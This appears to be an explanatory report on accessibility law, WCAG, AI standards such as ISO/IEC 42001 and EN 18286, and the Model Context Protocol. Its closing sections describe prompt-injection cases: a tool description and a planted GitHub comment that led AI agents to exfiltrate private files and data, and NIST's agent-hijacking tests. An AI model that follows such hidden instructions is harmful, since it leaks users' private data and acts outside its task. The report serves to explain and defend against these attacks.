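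Nobody knows when WCAG 3.0 will be ready. The charter proposed in June 2026 gives an expected completion date of the fourth quarter of 2027, but its main goal is a Candidate Recommendation, a stage before the final standard. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) puts the finished version in 2028 at the earliest. Members of the group are less hopeful. At a January meeting, one said of reaching even the candidate stage within four years, "I’d sign up for that but I don’t buy it," according to minutes quoted in HTML5 Accessibility's *last week in wai 3* (2026).

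The work is slow partly because of how it is done. De Vries (2025), in *Accessibility standards*, describes about 100 active contributors working by consensus through weekly calls of up to two hours. They also have to avoid disrupting everyone who has built on version 2. The group lists the burden of conforming to two versions among the project's risks, and W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* says version 2 will remain valid for several years after version 3 is final. In the early 2030s, the contrast formula of 2008 will therefore probably still determine which greys are acceptable.

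## Accessibility law and measured compliance, since 1998

W3C cannot make anyone follow its accessibility guidelines, but legislators, judges and government buyers have given them legal force since 1998. Even so, about 96% of popular home pages still have accessibility faults that a program can detect.

### Federal purchasing and an outdated rule

The first binding American rules covered technology that the federal government buys. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act had called for accessible technology in federal agencies since 1986, but disabled people had no way to enforce it. In August 1998 Congress rewrote Section 508 to require agencies to make the technology they bought, built or used accessible to disabled employees and members of the public, unless this would be an undue burden. People could now file complaints and sue. The Access Board, a federal agency that also writes rules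 on ramps and doorways, published the technical requirements in December 2000, and they took effect for new purchases in June 2001.

Like the "C2 by '92" policy, Section 508 used government purchasing to influence products that other customers also buy. But the checking was lighter. A supplier normally grades its own product on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, and the agency decides how far to believe it.

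The Access Board based 11 of its 16 requirements for websites on the most urgent checkpoints of WCAG 1.0. Some concerned frames and image maps, which designers commonly used in the 1990s but later largely gave up. None set a minimum contrast for text.

W3C replaced WCAG 1.0 in December 2008, but the US government kept using requirements based on it for another nine years. In 2006 the Access Board had formed a committee to revise them. The Board published drafts in 2010, 2011 and 2015, issued the final rule in January 2017 and gave agencies until January 2018 to comply. During that time an agency could buy a website with pale grey text on white and still meet every web requirement in Section 508. The new rule adopted levels A and AA of WCAG 2.0. W3C published version 2.1 less than five months after the deadline, and Section 508 still refers to 2.0.

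Federal regulations may incorporate only a specific edition of an outside standard, so that a private body cannot change the law by revising its own document. The Access Board therefore could not write "the latest version" into its rule, and adopting each update requires a new rule.

The government also did little to check compliance. Congress had asked the Justice Department to report on it every two years, but the department published no reports between 2012 and 2023. In the first government-wide assessment, at the end of 2023, less than 30 per cent of agencies' most viewed pages, documents and videos fully conformed.

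### Target and Domino's

Section 508 does not apply to private businesses, but the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does. The ADA bans discrimination in places such as shops and restaurants. Congress passed it in 1990, before the first public website existed, and it does not mention the web.

In 2006 the National Federation of the Blind sued the retailer Target, whose website lacked text alternatives for many images and required a mouse to complete a purchase. Target argued that the ADA covered its stores but not its website. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal court in San Francisco, let most of the case go ahead because customers used the website together with the stores, for instance to find a branch or refill a prescription. She dismissed the claims about online services that had no connection to the stores. Target settled in 2008 and set up a $6 million fund for blind Californians.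 It also agreed to follow guidelines attached to the settlement and to let the federation test the site for three years.

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 after he could not order a pizza through its website and app. Domino's argued that it would be unfair to hold it liable when the Justice Department had never explained what an accessible website was. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in January 2019. The appeals court reasoned that Domino's had known for decades that it had to communicate effectively with disabled customers, and that companies often have to work out for themselves how to obey a general law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2021 the trial court found that the website violated the ADA and ordered Domino's to make it comply with WCAG 2.0.

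The court could decide whether Domino's had broken the law by asking whether a blind customer was able to order a pizza, which required no technical rule. It then needed WCAG to tell the company what to repair. The Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD failed on appeal because it lacked this kind of detail about what the company had to fix.

Courts elsewhere in the United States have read the ADA more narrowly, particularly for businesses that exist only online. In *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, the accessibility consultant Nakata (2026) concludes from that month's cases that the outcome depends on where the plaintiff sues.

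### A federal rule, postponed

The Justice Department began work on a web rule in 2010, abandoned it in 2017, started again in 2023 and finished in April 2024. The rule requires state and local governments, including public schools and universities, to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA on their websites and apps, including those that contractors provide. On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both compliance dates.

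| Public body | Date in the 2024 rule | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller population, or a special district | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The new dates still stood on 28 November, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*.

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) explains that officials had overestimated public bodies' ability to comply. Many lacked money and staff, and generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. The department also feared that disabled people would sue public bodies that missed the deadline.

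The department's complaint about WCAG itself is much weaker. The official copy of WCAG 2.1 links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit at any time, and the department argues that these edits change the requirements. But those pages are not binding, and the department acknowledges that its rule adopts the fixed text of 2018. It has a better point about the banner on that copy, "This version is outdated!", which could easily confuse a town clerk.

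The Department of Justice estimates that the delay will save public bodies $2.8 billion, because they will pay the initial cost, about $17 billion, one year later and avoid a year of upkeep. It could not estimate what disabled people would lose. But the rule's benefits exceed its costs by an average of $1.3 billion a year even with the later dates, according to the department's earlier analysis. If that is right, the delay probably costs the public more than it saves.

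The requirements may also change. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the department plans to look for ways to make compliance cheaper. If the department proposes no changes and sees no reason for another delay, it expects to apply the rule on the new dates. Private businesses still have no equivalent rule, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats this one as a possible guide to the contents of a future one.

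### The European standard

European Union law applies WCAG through a separate standard, EN 301 549. The European standards bodies wrote it at the Commission's request and first published it in 2014 to help governments buy accessible technology. It repeats WCAG's criteria for websites and also covers hardware, software and documents. Unlike many European standards, it is free to download.

A 2016 directive required EU countries to make the websites and apps of public bodies accessible. It applied to new sites from September 2019, to older ones from September 2020 and to apps from June 2021. Public bodies that followed the standard EN 301 549 were presumed to comply because the Official Journal had cited it.

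This arrangement made updating easier at first. W3C published WCAG 2.1 in June 2018, the standards bodies included it in a new edition of the European standard by August, and the Commission cited that edition in December. The Access Board had taken more than eight years to adopt WCAG 2.0. The next European update was slower. In June 2025 the current edition still used WCAG 2.1, although WCAG 2.2 had been out for 20 months.

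The standard has also spread outside Europe. McSaveney (2026) reports in *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* that New Zealand plans to base its next government standard on it. All government technology contracts would have to require conformity, so private software firms that want to sell to the state would have to follow the standard too.

The 2016 directive was unusual in requiring governments to look for violations. Each country must run automated checks on a sample of websites and have people examine a smaller sample in depth. At first, a country of ten million people had to scan at least 275 sites in each monitoring period and examine about 24 in depth. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. Its Government Digital Service found problems on nearly every public website it tested in 2020 and 2021. After receiving its findings, about 60 per cent of the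 owners fixed the problems or made a short-term plan to do so.

### The first cases under the European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act of 2019 extended the duty to many private businesses, including online shops, banks and sellers of e-books. It has applied since 28 June 2025. Service companies with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt. When the Act began to apply, the EU had not yet cited a harmonised standard for it in the Official Journal, so companies that followed EN 301 549 were not presumed to comply.

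In July 2025 two French disability associations sent formal notices to the retailers Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard. A court in Lille issued the first ruling on 5 May 2026, in favour of Auchan. According to the website-testing company Silktide, it was the first ruling anywhere in the EU under a national version of the Act. According to PinMeTo's *EU Accessibility Act enforcement reaches major retailers*, the associations lost over which French statute applied, though the court acknowledged that Auchan's site fell short of accessibility standards.

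A month later a court in Caen ruled against Carrefour. The company had argued that it already met 71 per cent of the French accessibility criteria, according to TIC's en la Web's *El 71% de accesibilidad no te salva* (2026). The judge reasonably treated accessibility as a duty to achieve a result, not merely to make an effort, since a shop can meet 71 per cent of the criteria and still have a checkout that no blind customer can use. The court gave Carrefour six months to repair its website and app and set a penalty of €500 for each day after that. A year of penalties would come to €182,500. Repairs could easily cost a large retailer more, so the pressure to comply depends on bad publicity and the prospect of a heavier penalty later.

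Regulators have been gentler. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Sweden's telecoms authority began reviewing online shops in October 2025, and that since May 2026 Italy's digital agency has given companies a deadline to correct faults before it starts formal proceedings. *European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026), a marketing agency's article, found no published fines by late November 2026. *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis, 2026) notes that penalties have been fewer than many people predicted.

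### Eight scans of a million home pages

WebAIM, an accessibility group in Utah, has scanned the home pages of about a million popular websites every February since 2019. Its program, WAVE, loads each page and checks it for faults that very probably violate WCAG at level A or AA, such as an image with no text alternative. A page fails if the program finds at least one such fault.

| Year | Home pages with a detected failure | Average errors per page |
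|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

Most of the faults are simple. WebAIM (2025) found that six types accounted for 96 per cent of all errors in that year's scan. The most common was low-contrast text, found on 79.1 per cent of pages, followed by missing text alternatives and missing form labels.

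The share of failing pages is a poor measure of progress. The average page in 2025 had 1,257 elements, such as links, images and blocks of text, and 4.1 per cent of them had a detected error. If developers removed 94 per cent of these errors, about one element in 400 would still be faulty. If the remaining errors were scattered at random, about 96 per cent of pages would still fail. Real errors cluster on the worst pages, so fewer pages would fail, but much of the improvement could still go unnoticed.

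Errors per page are more informative. A blind visitor met almost as many detectable barriers on the average home page in 2026 as in 2019. The average page grew from 782 elements to 1,437 over that period, so the share of elements with an error fell from 7.6 to 3.9 per cent. WebAIM does not treat this fall as proof of progress, because many of the added elements are invisible containers, which lower the share without removing any errors.

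The sample and the program also change. WebAIM (2024) switched to a different list of popular sites and made its tests more comprehensive that year, which could explain part of the jump from 50 to 56.8 errors. The designer Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would regard the small change in the failure rate since 2019 as normal variation. With a million pages, however, sampling error is only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so it cannot explain the rise from 94.8 to 95.9 per cent. Two years are still too few to establish a new trend. WebAIM suspects that developers' growing reliance on outside code and AI coding tools contributed to the rise, which is plausible, but the scan does not record who or what wrote each page.

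### What the scans miss

Automated tests find only some violations. WebAIM (2020) estimated that a program can detect 25 to 35 per cent of possible failures. HTTP Archive cites a British government comparison in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the errors.

A scan of the railway's ticket page would catch two of its four faults: the basket picture without a text alternative and the date field without a label. It would probably miss the "Buy" button that the Tab key skips, because the button is coded as ordinary text, and it could at best flag the large bold words as a possible heading. If the railway gave the basket picture the text "image123", the scan might count that fault as repaired. Because scans miss faults like these, WebAIM (2019) guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of home pages fully conformed.

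Home pages are also only part of a site. *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* (Davies, 2026) reports a scan of 59,400 product pages from online shops, done with a different program in the summer of 2026. The failure rate was again 96 per cent. The program found at least one fault in its most serious category on 64 per cent of the pages.

No scan can show what the web would be like without accessibility laws. The laws have achieved a lot if growing complexity would otherwise have raised the average to 80 errors a page, but very little if the average would have stayed at 56 anyway. Comparing sites that face stricter rules with sites that do not could help show how much difference the laws make.

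### Sites with and without strict rules

American government sites are clearly better than average. Home pages with .gov addresses averaged 30.5 errors in 2019 and 19.6 in 2025, a fall of 36 per cent, while the average for all pages fell by 14 per cent. WebAIM concludes from such differences that regulation and support help.

The comparison favours regulation, but not decisively. Government pages rarely carry advertising, which WebAIM found to be among the strongest predictors of errors. These pages already had about half the average number of errors in 2019, so the annual scans began too late to show what Section 508 changed. The change of sample also reduced the number of .gov pages from 5,686 in 2022 to 1,967 in 2025, so the later figure covers a somewhat different group.

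In an older study, Stephanie Hackett, Bambang Parmanto and Xiaoming Zeng used archived copies of websites from 1997 to 2002 to compare a random sample with US government sites. Both groups became more complex, but the government sites stayed accessible while the random sites became less so. This is better evidence than a single year's ranking because it follows both groups over time. However, the web requirements of Section 508 took effect only in June 2001. Agencies may have prepared for them early, or may have cared more about accessibility from the start.

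Government sites still have many accessibility errors despite the rules. Across all countries, their home pages averaged 42.4 errors in 2026, according to GPSJ's *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* (2026). That is 24 per cent below the overall average, but it still leaves many obstacles for people doing tasks such as renewing a permit.

### Compliance in a line of code

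A business that fears a lawsuit may be tempted to use an "overlay", a program from another company that alters each page in the visitor's browser. The owner installs it by adding a line of code to the website. The overlay may add missing labels, guess at descriptions of images and offer a menu for changing colours or text size. On the ticket page, it might recognise a basket in the picture, but it would have to guess that the picture leads to the checkout.

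accessiBe advertised that its overlay, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. According to Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million*, the FTC said the tool failed to make basic parts of websites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of paying for articles and reviews that looked independent. The final order of April 2025 required the company to pay $1 million and barred it from making such claims without evidence, but did not ban the product.

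WebAIM found fewer errors on pages with overlays than on pages overall, with averages of 36.9 for AudioEye's, 42.9 for UserWay's and 50.5 for accessiBe's, compared with 56.8 for all pages. But it had switched off any overlay that would manipulate the results, so these figures are weak evidence of what the overlays do. Companies that pay for an overlay may already have been giving accessibility more attention.

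Overlays sell partly because few website owners can judge whether they work. Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* says the promise of an inexpensive solution attracted many businesses. The owner sees a badge and a menu on the page but doesn't hear what a blind visitor hears, much as a careless auditor's customer sees a certificate but not how poor the audit was.

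### Do lawsuits improve websites?

The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, which defends businesses, counted 814 web accessibility suits in US federal courts in 2017 and 2,452 in 2024. Many supporters of accessibility consider these suits necessary, because the Justice Department has no technical rule for private businesses and brings few cases itself. Private plaintiffs brought the cases against Target and Domino's.

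Critics reply that the suits reward settlements more than repairs. Under the ADA a private plaintiff can win a court order and lawyers' fees but no damages, though California law adds at least $4,000 for each offence. Suppose that repairing a shop's website costs $30,000 and settling a suit costs $10,000. If the shop has a 5 per cent chance of being sued each year, ignoring the problem costs it an average of $500 a year. Even after a suit, the cheapest response may be to settle and hope that nobody else sues. The plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to check whether the site was repaired, and disabled customers cannot easily check because most settlements are confidential. About four in ten federal suits in 2024 were against companies that had already been sued, according to UsableNet, which sells accessibility services.

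The best evidence that lawsuits improve accessibility comes from the industries that plaintiffs sued most. WebAIM (2022) partly credits lawsuits for a sharp fall in errors on food and drink sites, and also notes a fall on shopping sites.

| Average errors per home page | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 60.9 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Food and drink | 66.1 | 46.4 | 50.4 |
| Shopping | 90.5 | 72.9 | 71.2 |

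Errors fell by 30 per cent in two years on food and drink sites, compared with 19 per cent on shopping sites and 17 per cent across all sites. By 2025 food and drink sites had lost part of their gain and were close to the overall average again, while shopping sites still had the most errors of any category. The later comparison is rough because WebAIM had changed its sample and how it classified sites. The pandemic led restaurants to rebuild their websites for online orders, which could have improved them without any lawsuits.

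Lawsuits probably make some businesses repair their sites, but these figures suggest a modest and perhaps temporary effect on an industry as a whole. The terms of a settlement matter more than the number of suits. Target's settlement required it to let the National Federation of the Blind test its site for three years, so the people with the strongest interest in the repairs could check whether the company had made them.

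## Standards for AI from formal bodies and industry consortia, since 2017

Lawmakers who wanted accessible websites could cite guidelines W3C had already written, but the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 before anyone had finished the standards meant to explain it. Two years later, it had to postpone part of the law.

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI vocabulary. Others cover the quality of training data, ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and methods for reducing unwanted bias. These documents mostly offer definitions, methods and guidance, and none sets a level of accuracy or safety that every model must reach.

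### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard built like ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a company again chooses a scope, assesses its risks and justifies any controls it leaves out.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To be certified, it must write a policy on AI and name the people responsible. The standard's 38 controls include recording where training data came from, testing a system before release and telling customers what it is meant for. The company must also assess how its software could affect individuals, groups and society. That assessment covers the applicants, who did not buy the product and may not know an employer is using it.

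The certificate means that an auditor found a working management system, not that the software ranks people well. The company might let its tool wrongly reject qualified women up to 5 percentage points more often than qualified men, while a competitor allows 25 points. If both measure the gap, record it and stay within their own limits, both could be certified, although a good auditor would question the competitor closely. A developer may also replace its model several times before the certificate expires. The yearly audits check whether the company followed its procedures for the new models, but don't test the models themselves.

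Several large developers have announced certificates. Amazon Web Services did so in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which offers customers models from various developers. Anthropic followed in January 2025, and Microsoft announced one for its 365 Copilot assistant in March. Anthropic's certifier was Schellman, the audit firm whose director later complained about copied SOC 2 reports.

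All three announcements came before ISO and IEC published their rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. The standard adds to the general requirements for certification bodies by covering what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This makes it harder for a certifier to sell a quick audit by people who have never worked with a machine-learning system. Like the rules for ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers, the standard matters only if customers insist on accredited certificates.

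So far, few customers seem to insist on AI standards. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use them. The interviewees said that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, although companies were beginning to use one, ISO/IEC 42001. One reason was competition from similar documents by government institutes and by industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons. Roberts and Ziosi add that a general-purpose model has customers in every industry, so no single buyer has the power over its developer that a supermarket chain has over a supplier. They could not check the interviewees' accounts of adoption against data, because nobody publishes a record of which firms use which standards.

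### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Harmonised standards set out these duties in detail, as they do elsewhere in European product law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes most of the steps such a standard goes through.

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. It lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover and sets a deadline.
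2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. The national bodies comment and vote in a public enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished text reflects the Act, usually with the help of outside consultants.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. This creates the presumption of compliance, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

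The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. A revised request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August, and the committee missed that too, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of publishing the standards by the last quarter of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next edition.

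Skipping the vote saves months, but if a national body finds a real fault during the enquiry, the standard may gain legal effect with the fault still in it. In 2007, by contrast, W3C sent its accessibility guidelines back a stage because comments had led to such large changes.

By October 2026 one of the requested standards had completed the route. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

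| Requested area | Main document | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
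| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | No separate draft on Luxembourg's list of major ones | – |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk-management draft had seemed likely to follow soon after. JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

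EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have a quality management system. The company with the ranking software can now rely on a presumption that it meets that article, but not that its data, accuracy or human oversight arrangements are good enough. The standard therefore changes less for this company than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims in announcing that it "changes everything".

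A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not give it the presumption either. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The 25-point example shows the mismatch. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation weigh risks against its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever the provider's objectives are. Some of the certification work is still useful, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advises certified companies to use a mapping between their existing system and the Act.

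### Whether the committee was slow

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It postponed the duties for systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One stated reason was the missing standards. Raposo (2026), in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

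The first deadline was unrealistic. The Commission allowed 23 months, but European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission also sent its request 14 months before the Act's final text appeared, so the experts began writing detailed rules while Parliament and the member states were still changing the law. EN 18286 came out 38 months after the request, which missed the Commission's deadline but was faster than the average European standard.

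In 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Joint work might have saved effort and given companies the same text worldwide, but the European committee would have had to agree on it with countries that aren't bound by the AI Act.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time a standard takes from six years to four. It also wants clearer rules on "common specifications", a fallback for when a standard is not ready. Four years would still have been too long for the AI Act's original timetable.

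### Who decides how much bias is acceptable

A committee cannot settle what is fair by measurement, as it can settle the thickness of insulation by measuring when cables overheat. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A ranking tool that makes no mistakes selects 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. To select both at the same rate, it would have to take 40 of each, turning away ten qualified men and accepting ten unqualified women. Some people would call the first result fair because it treats equally qualified applicants alike. Others would object that fewer women are qualified because they had less access to training. Engineers can calculate the selection rates among all applicants and among qualified ones, but they have no special expertise in deciding which the law should equalise.

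In *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge examine how the Commission keeps control of such questions after handing them to private bodies. They studied more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record. Some of the Commission's powers are formal. EU law recognises only CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms body ETSI as authors of harmonised standards, and the EU could withdraw that recognition. The Commission feared that multinationals had gained too many votes, especially in ETSI, so since a 2022 amendment only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission also pays part of the three bodies' budgets, writes the requests for standards and can refuse to cite the standards they produce.

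Once the standards bodies accept a request, the Commission formally has no say over the standards' content until they finish. But it told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved "much more than usual" in the AI standards, with several officials following the discussions. Hennessy and Mügge heard from committee members that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act. They treat this cautiously because they had few sources and the meetings are confidential. One policymaker told them that knowledge of the subject, not political pressure, wins arguments in these committees.

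Elected legislators passed the Act, so officials have a good case for defending its meaning against companies that would prefer a weaker one. JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, many of them from large technology firms, and civil society groups allege that those firms have captured the process. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that interference by officials could damage the standing of European standards, which rests partly on the committees' independence. Confidentiality makes both problems worse because outsiders cannot tell whether a company or an official weakened a clause. On 27 November 2026, after an inquiry, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

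Language models make the problem of fairness harder. A ranking tool does a single task, so a tester can at least count whom it rejects. The same language model may summarise CVs, write references and answer questions about immigration, and its developer updates it often. A bias in the model can carry over into every product built on it. Roberts and Ziosi chose this subject for their interviews because it is fairly mature, and still found the standards lagging. The main ISO and IEC document on treating bias, published in 2024, covers systems that classify things or predict numbers, and was not written specifically for language models.

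The interviewees praised the international bodies for their reputation, careful procedures and wide membership, but doubted that they could keep up with the technology or settle disputes about values. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should standardise "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well. Newer, quicker organisations would work in partnership with them and write the detailed technical specifications for leading-edge problems. For the ranking software, a formal standard might require a company to test for bias and publish the method, while another body keeps the tests up to date. This division is sensible and much like the one between WCAG's fixed criteria and its changeable techniques. It doesn't settle who would hold the quicker organisations accountable to the public, especially if the companies being tested pay for them.

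### NIST's framework and its first drafts

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Its four functions are to govern an organisation's use of AI, map the context and possible harms, measure the risks and manage them. As with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so Choi's objection to using that framework as a legal minimum applies here too. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, however, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's version of the AI framework for generative AI, or a similar framework.

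NIST also started a pilot project for "zero drafts" in 2025 to speed up formal standards. Its staff collect suggestions from anyone who wants to contribute, write a first text and hand it to a standards body, which can change it as it likes. The first topics included how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. A small company can comment without joining a committee. At ISO, however, a draft still has to go through the usual rounds of comments and votes, and a good first text will not settle a dispute about how much bias to allow.

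Nobody knows whether these standards work. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST that does not necessarily represent its views, finds very little research on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and hardly any on standards for emerging technologies. People in the field often treat publishing a standard as the goal. The easy measures, such as the number of certified products or of laws that cite a standard, measure how widely a standard is used rather than what it achieves.

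Lane, an economist, proposes that standards bodies say in advance what a standard should change and how, and then compare the result with what would have happened without it. Her main example is software that decides whether two records refer to the same person. Suppose that in a year the share of wrong matches falls from 8 to 5 per cent among organisations that adopt a standard for this task, and from 8 to 6 per cent among the others because everybody's software improved. The standard then accounts for at most one percentage point of the three-point fall among adopters.

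As in the research on ISO/IEC 27001, firms that choose to adopt a standard may still differ from the rest, which would make the standard's effect harder to measure. The EU's staggered deadlines could reduce this problem because they determine when a firm has to comply. But somebody would need to start collecting data on high-risk systems before December 2027, since waiting until the standards are in use would leave no baseline for comparison.

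### A common plug for AI tools

Roberts and Ziosi saw little demand for standards that connect AI systems to each other, and remarked that AI is not like a railway gauge. Demand soon grew when companies began to use language models as agents, which look things up and take actions in other software.

A language model can only produce text or other output, so to check a calendar it needs a program that passes its request to the calendar and returns the answer. Before there was a standard, developers had to write a separate program for each pair of application and tool, so 10 applications and 20 tools could need 200 of them. With a shared interface, each application and each tool needs only one connection, or 30 in all.

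Anthropic released such an interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free hour on Thursday.

1. The assistant's application connects to the calendar's MCP server, a small program that sits in front of the calendar, and asks what it offers.
2. The server returns a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a date.
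3. The application shows this list to the model along with the user's question.
4. The model replies with a request to use the "find free time" tool for Thursday.
5. The application sends the request to the server, ideally after asking the user's permission. The server looks in the calendar and returns the result.
6. The application gives the result to the model, which writes an answer.

MCP specifies the format of these messages but not the model, the calendar or the assistant's design, much as the container standard specified the corner fittings and left the walls to the manufacturer.

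Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. Unlike Sea-Land's corner fitting, which a patent covered at first, MCP was open-source software from the start, so nobody needed Anthropic's permission to use it. As more applications supported MCP, toolmakers had more reason to write servers for it, which made the protocol more useful to applications.

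Anthropic controlled the specification until December 2025, when it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among the supporters. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. The foundation's board handles money and membership, while the project's maintainers still decide technical questions and consider written proposals for changes. The move protects competitors against a sudden change in Anthropic's interests, but it gives no vote to the public or to national standards bodies. MCP went from release to shared governance in 13 months, about a third of the time between the Commission's request and the publication of EN 18286, though MCP's users had much less to disagree about.

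### When the plug fits too well

Making tools easier to connect also made it easier to connect dangerous ones. A model reads a tool's description as text and may follow instructions hidden in it. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description contained hidden instructions for the model to read a private file on the user's computer and send the contents along with the numbers, while the user saw only the sum.

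A tool that isn't malicious can also deliver malicious instructions. The following month Invariant Labs planted instructions in a public comment on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An assistant asked to look through the comments followed the instructions and copied information from the user's private projects into a public one, even though the server was working as designed.

Other problems resemble ordinary software fraud. In September 2025 the firm Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for sending email had been harmless for 15 versions, but the next version secretly sent its author a copy of every message. Checking the first version would not have protected a buyer, because the software changed afterward. Windows 2000 had a similar problem when the certified copy no longer matched what people were running.

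MCP's first version had no standard method for a remote server to check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 added one, but left it optional. Under the specification, a person also "should" be able to refuse a tool's use. This is only a recommendation, so an application that never offers that choice can still conform, just as an auditor could not fail a company for ignoring the recommendations in Britain's security code. Making the rule compulsory would help only a little, because someone who has to approve 50 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

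Toolmakers and application developers had an immediate reason to adopt the common interface, but they have a weaker reason to pay for security when the user bears much of the loss. Similarly, shipping containers that fit together were not necessarily safe, and governments addressed this with a treaty on strength tests. Security is harder to test than strength, however, because attackers can study what a certificate covers and look for a way around it.

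In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute reported tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The strongest attack in an existing set of tests succeeded 11 per cent of the time, but after specialists designed new attacks for that model, the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A standard that required developers to pass the existing tests would have made the agent look far safer than it was.

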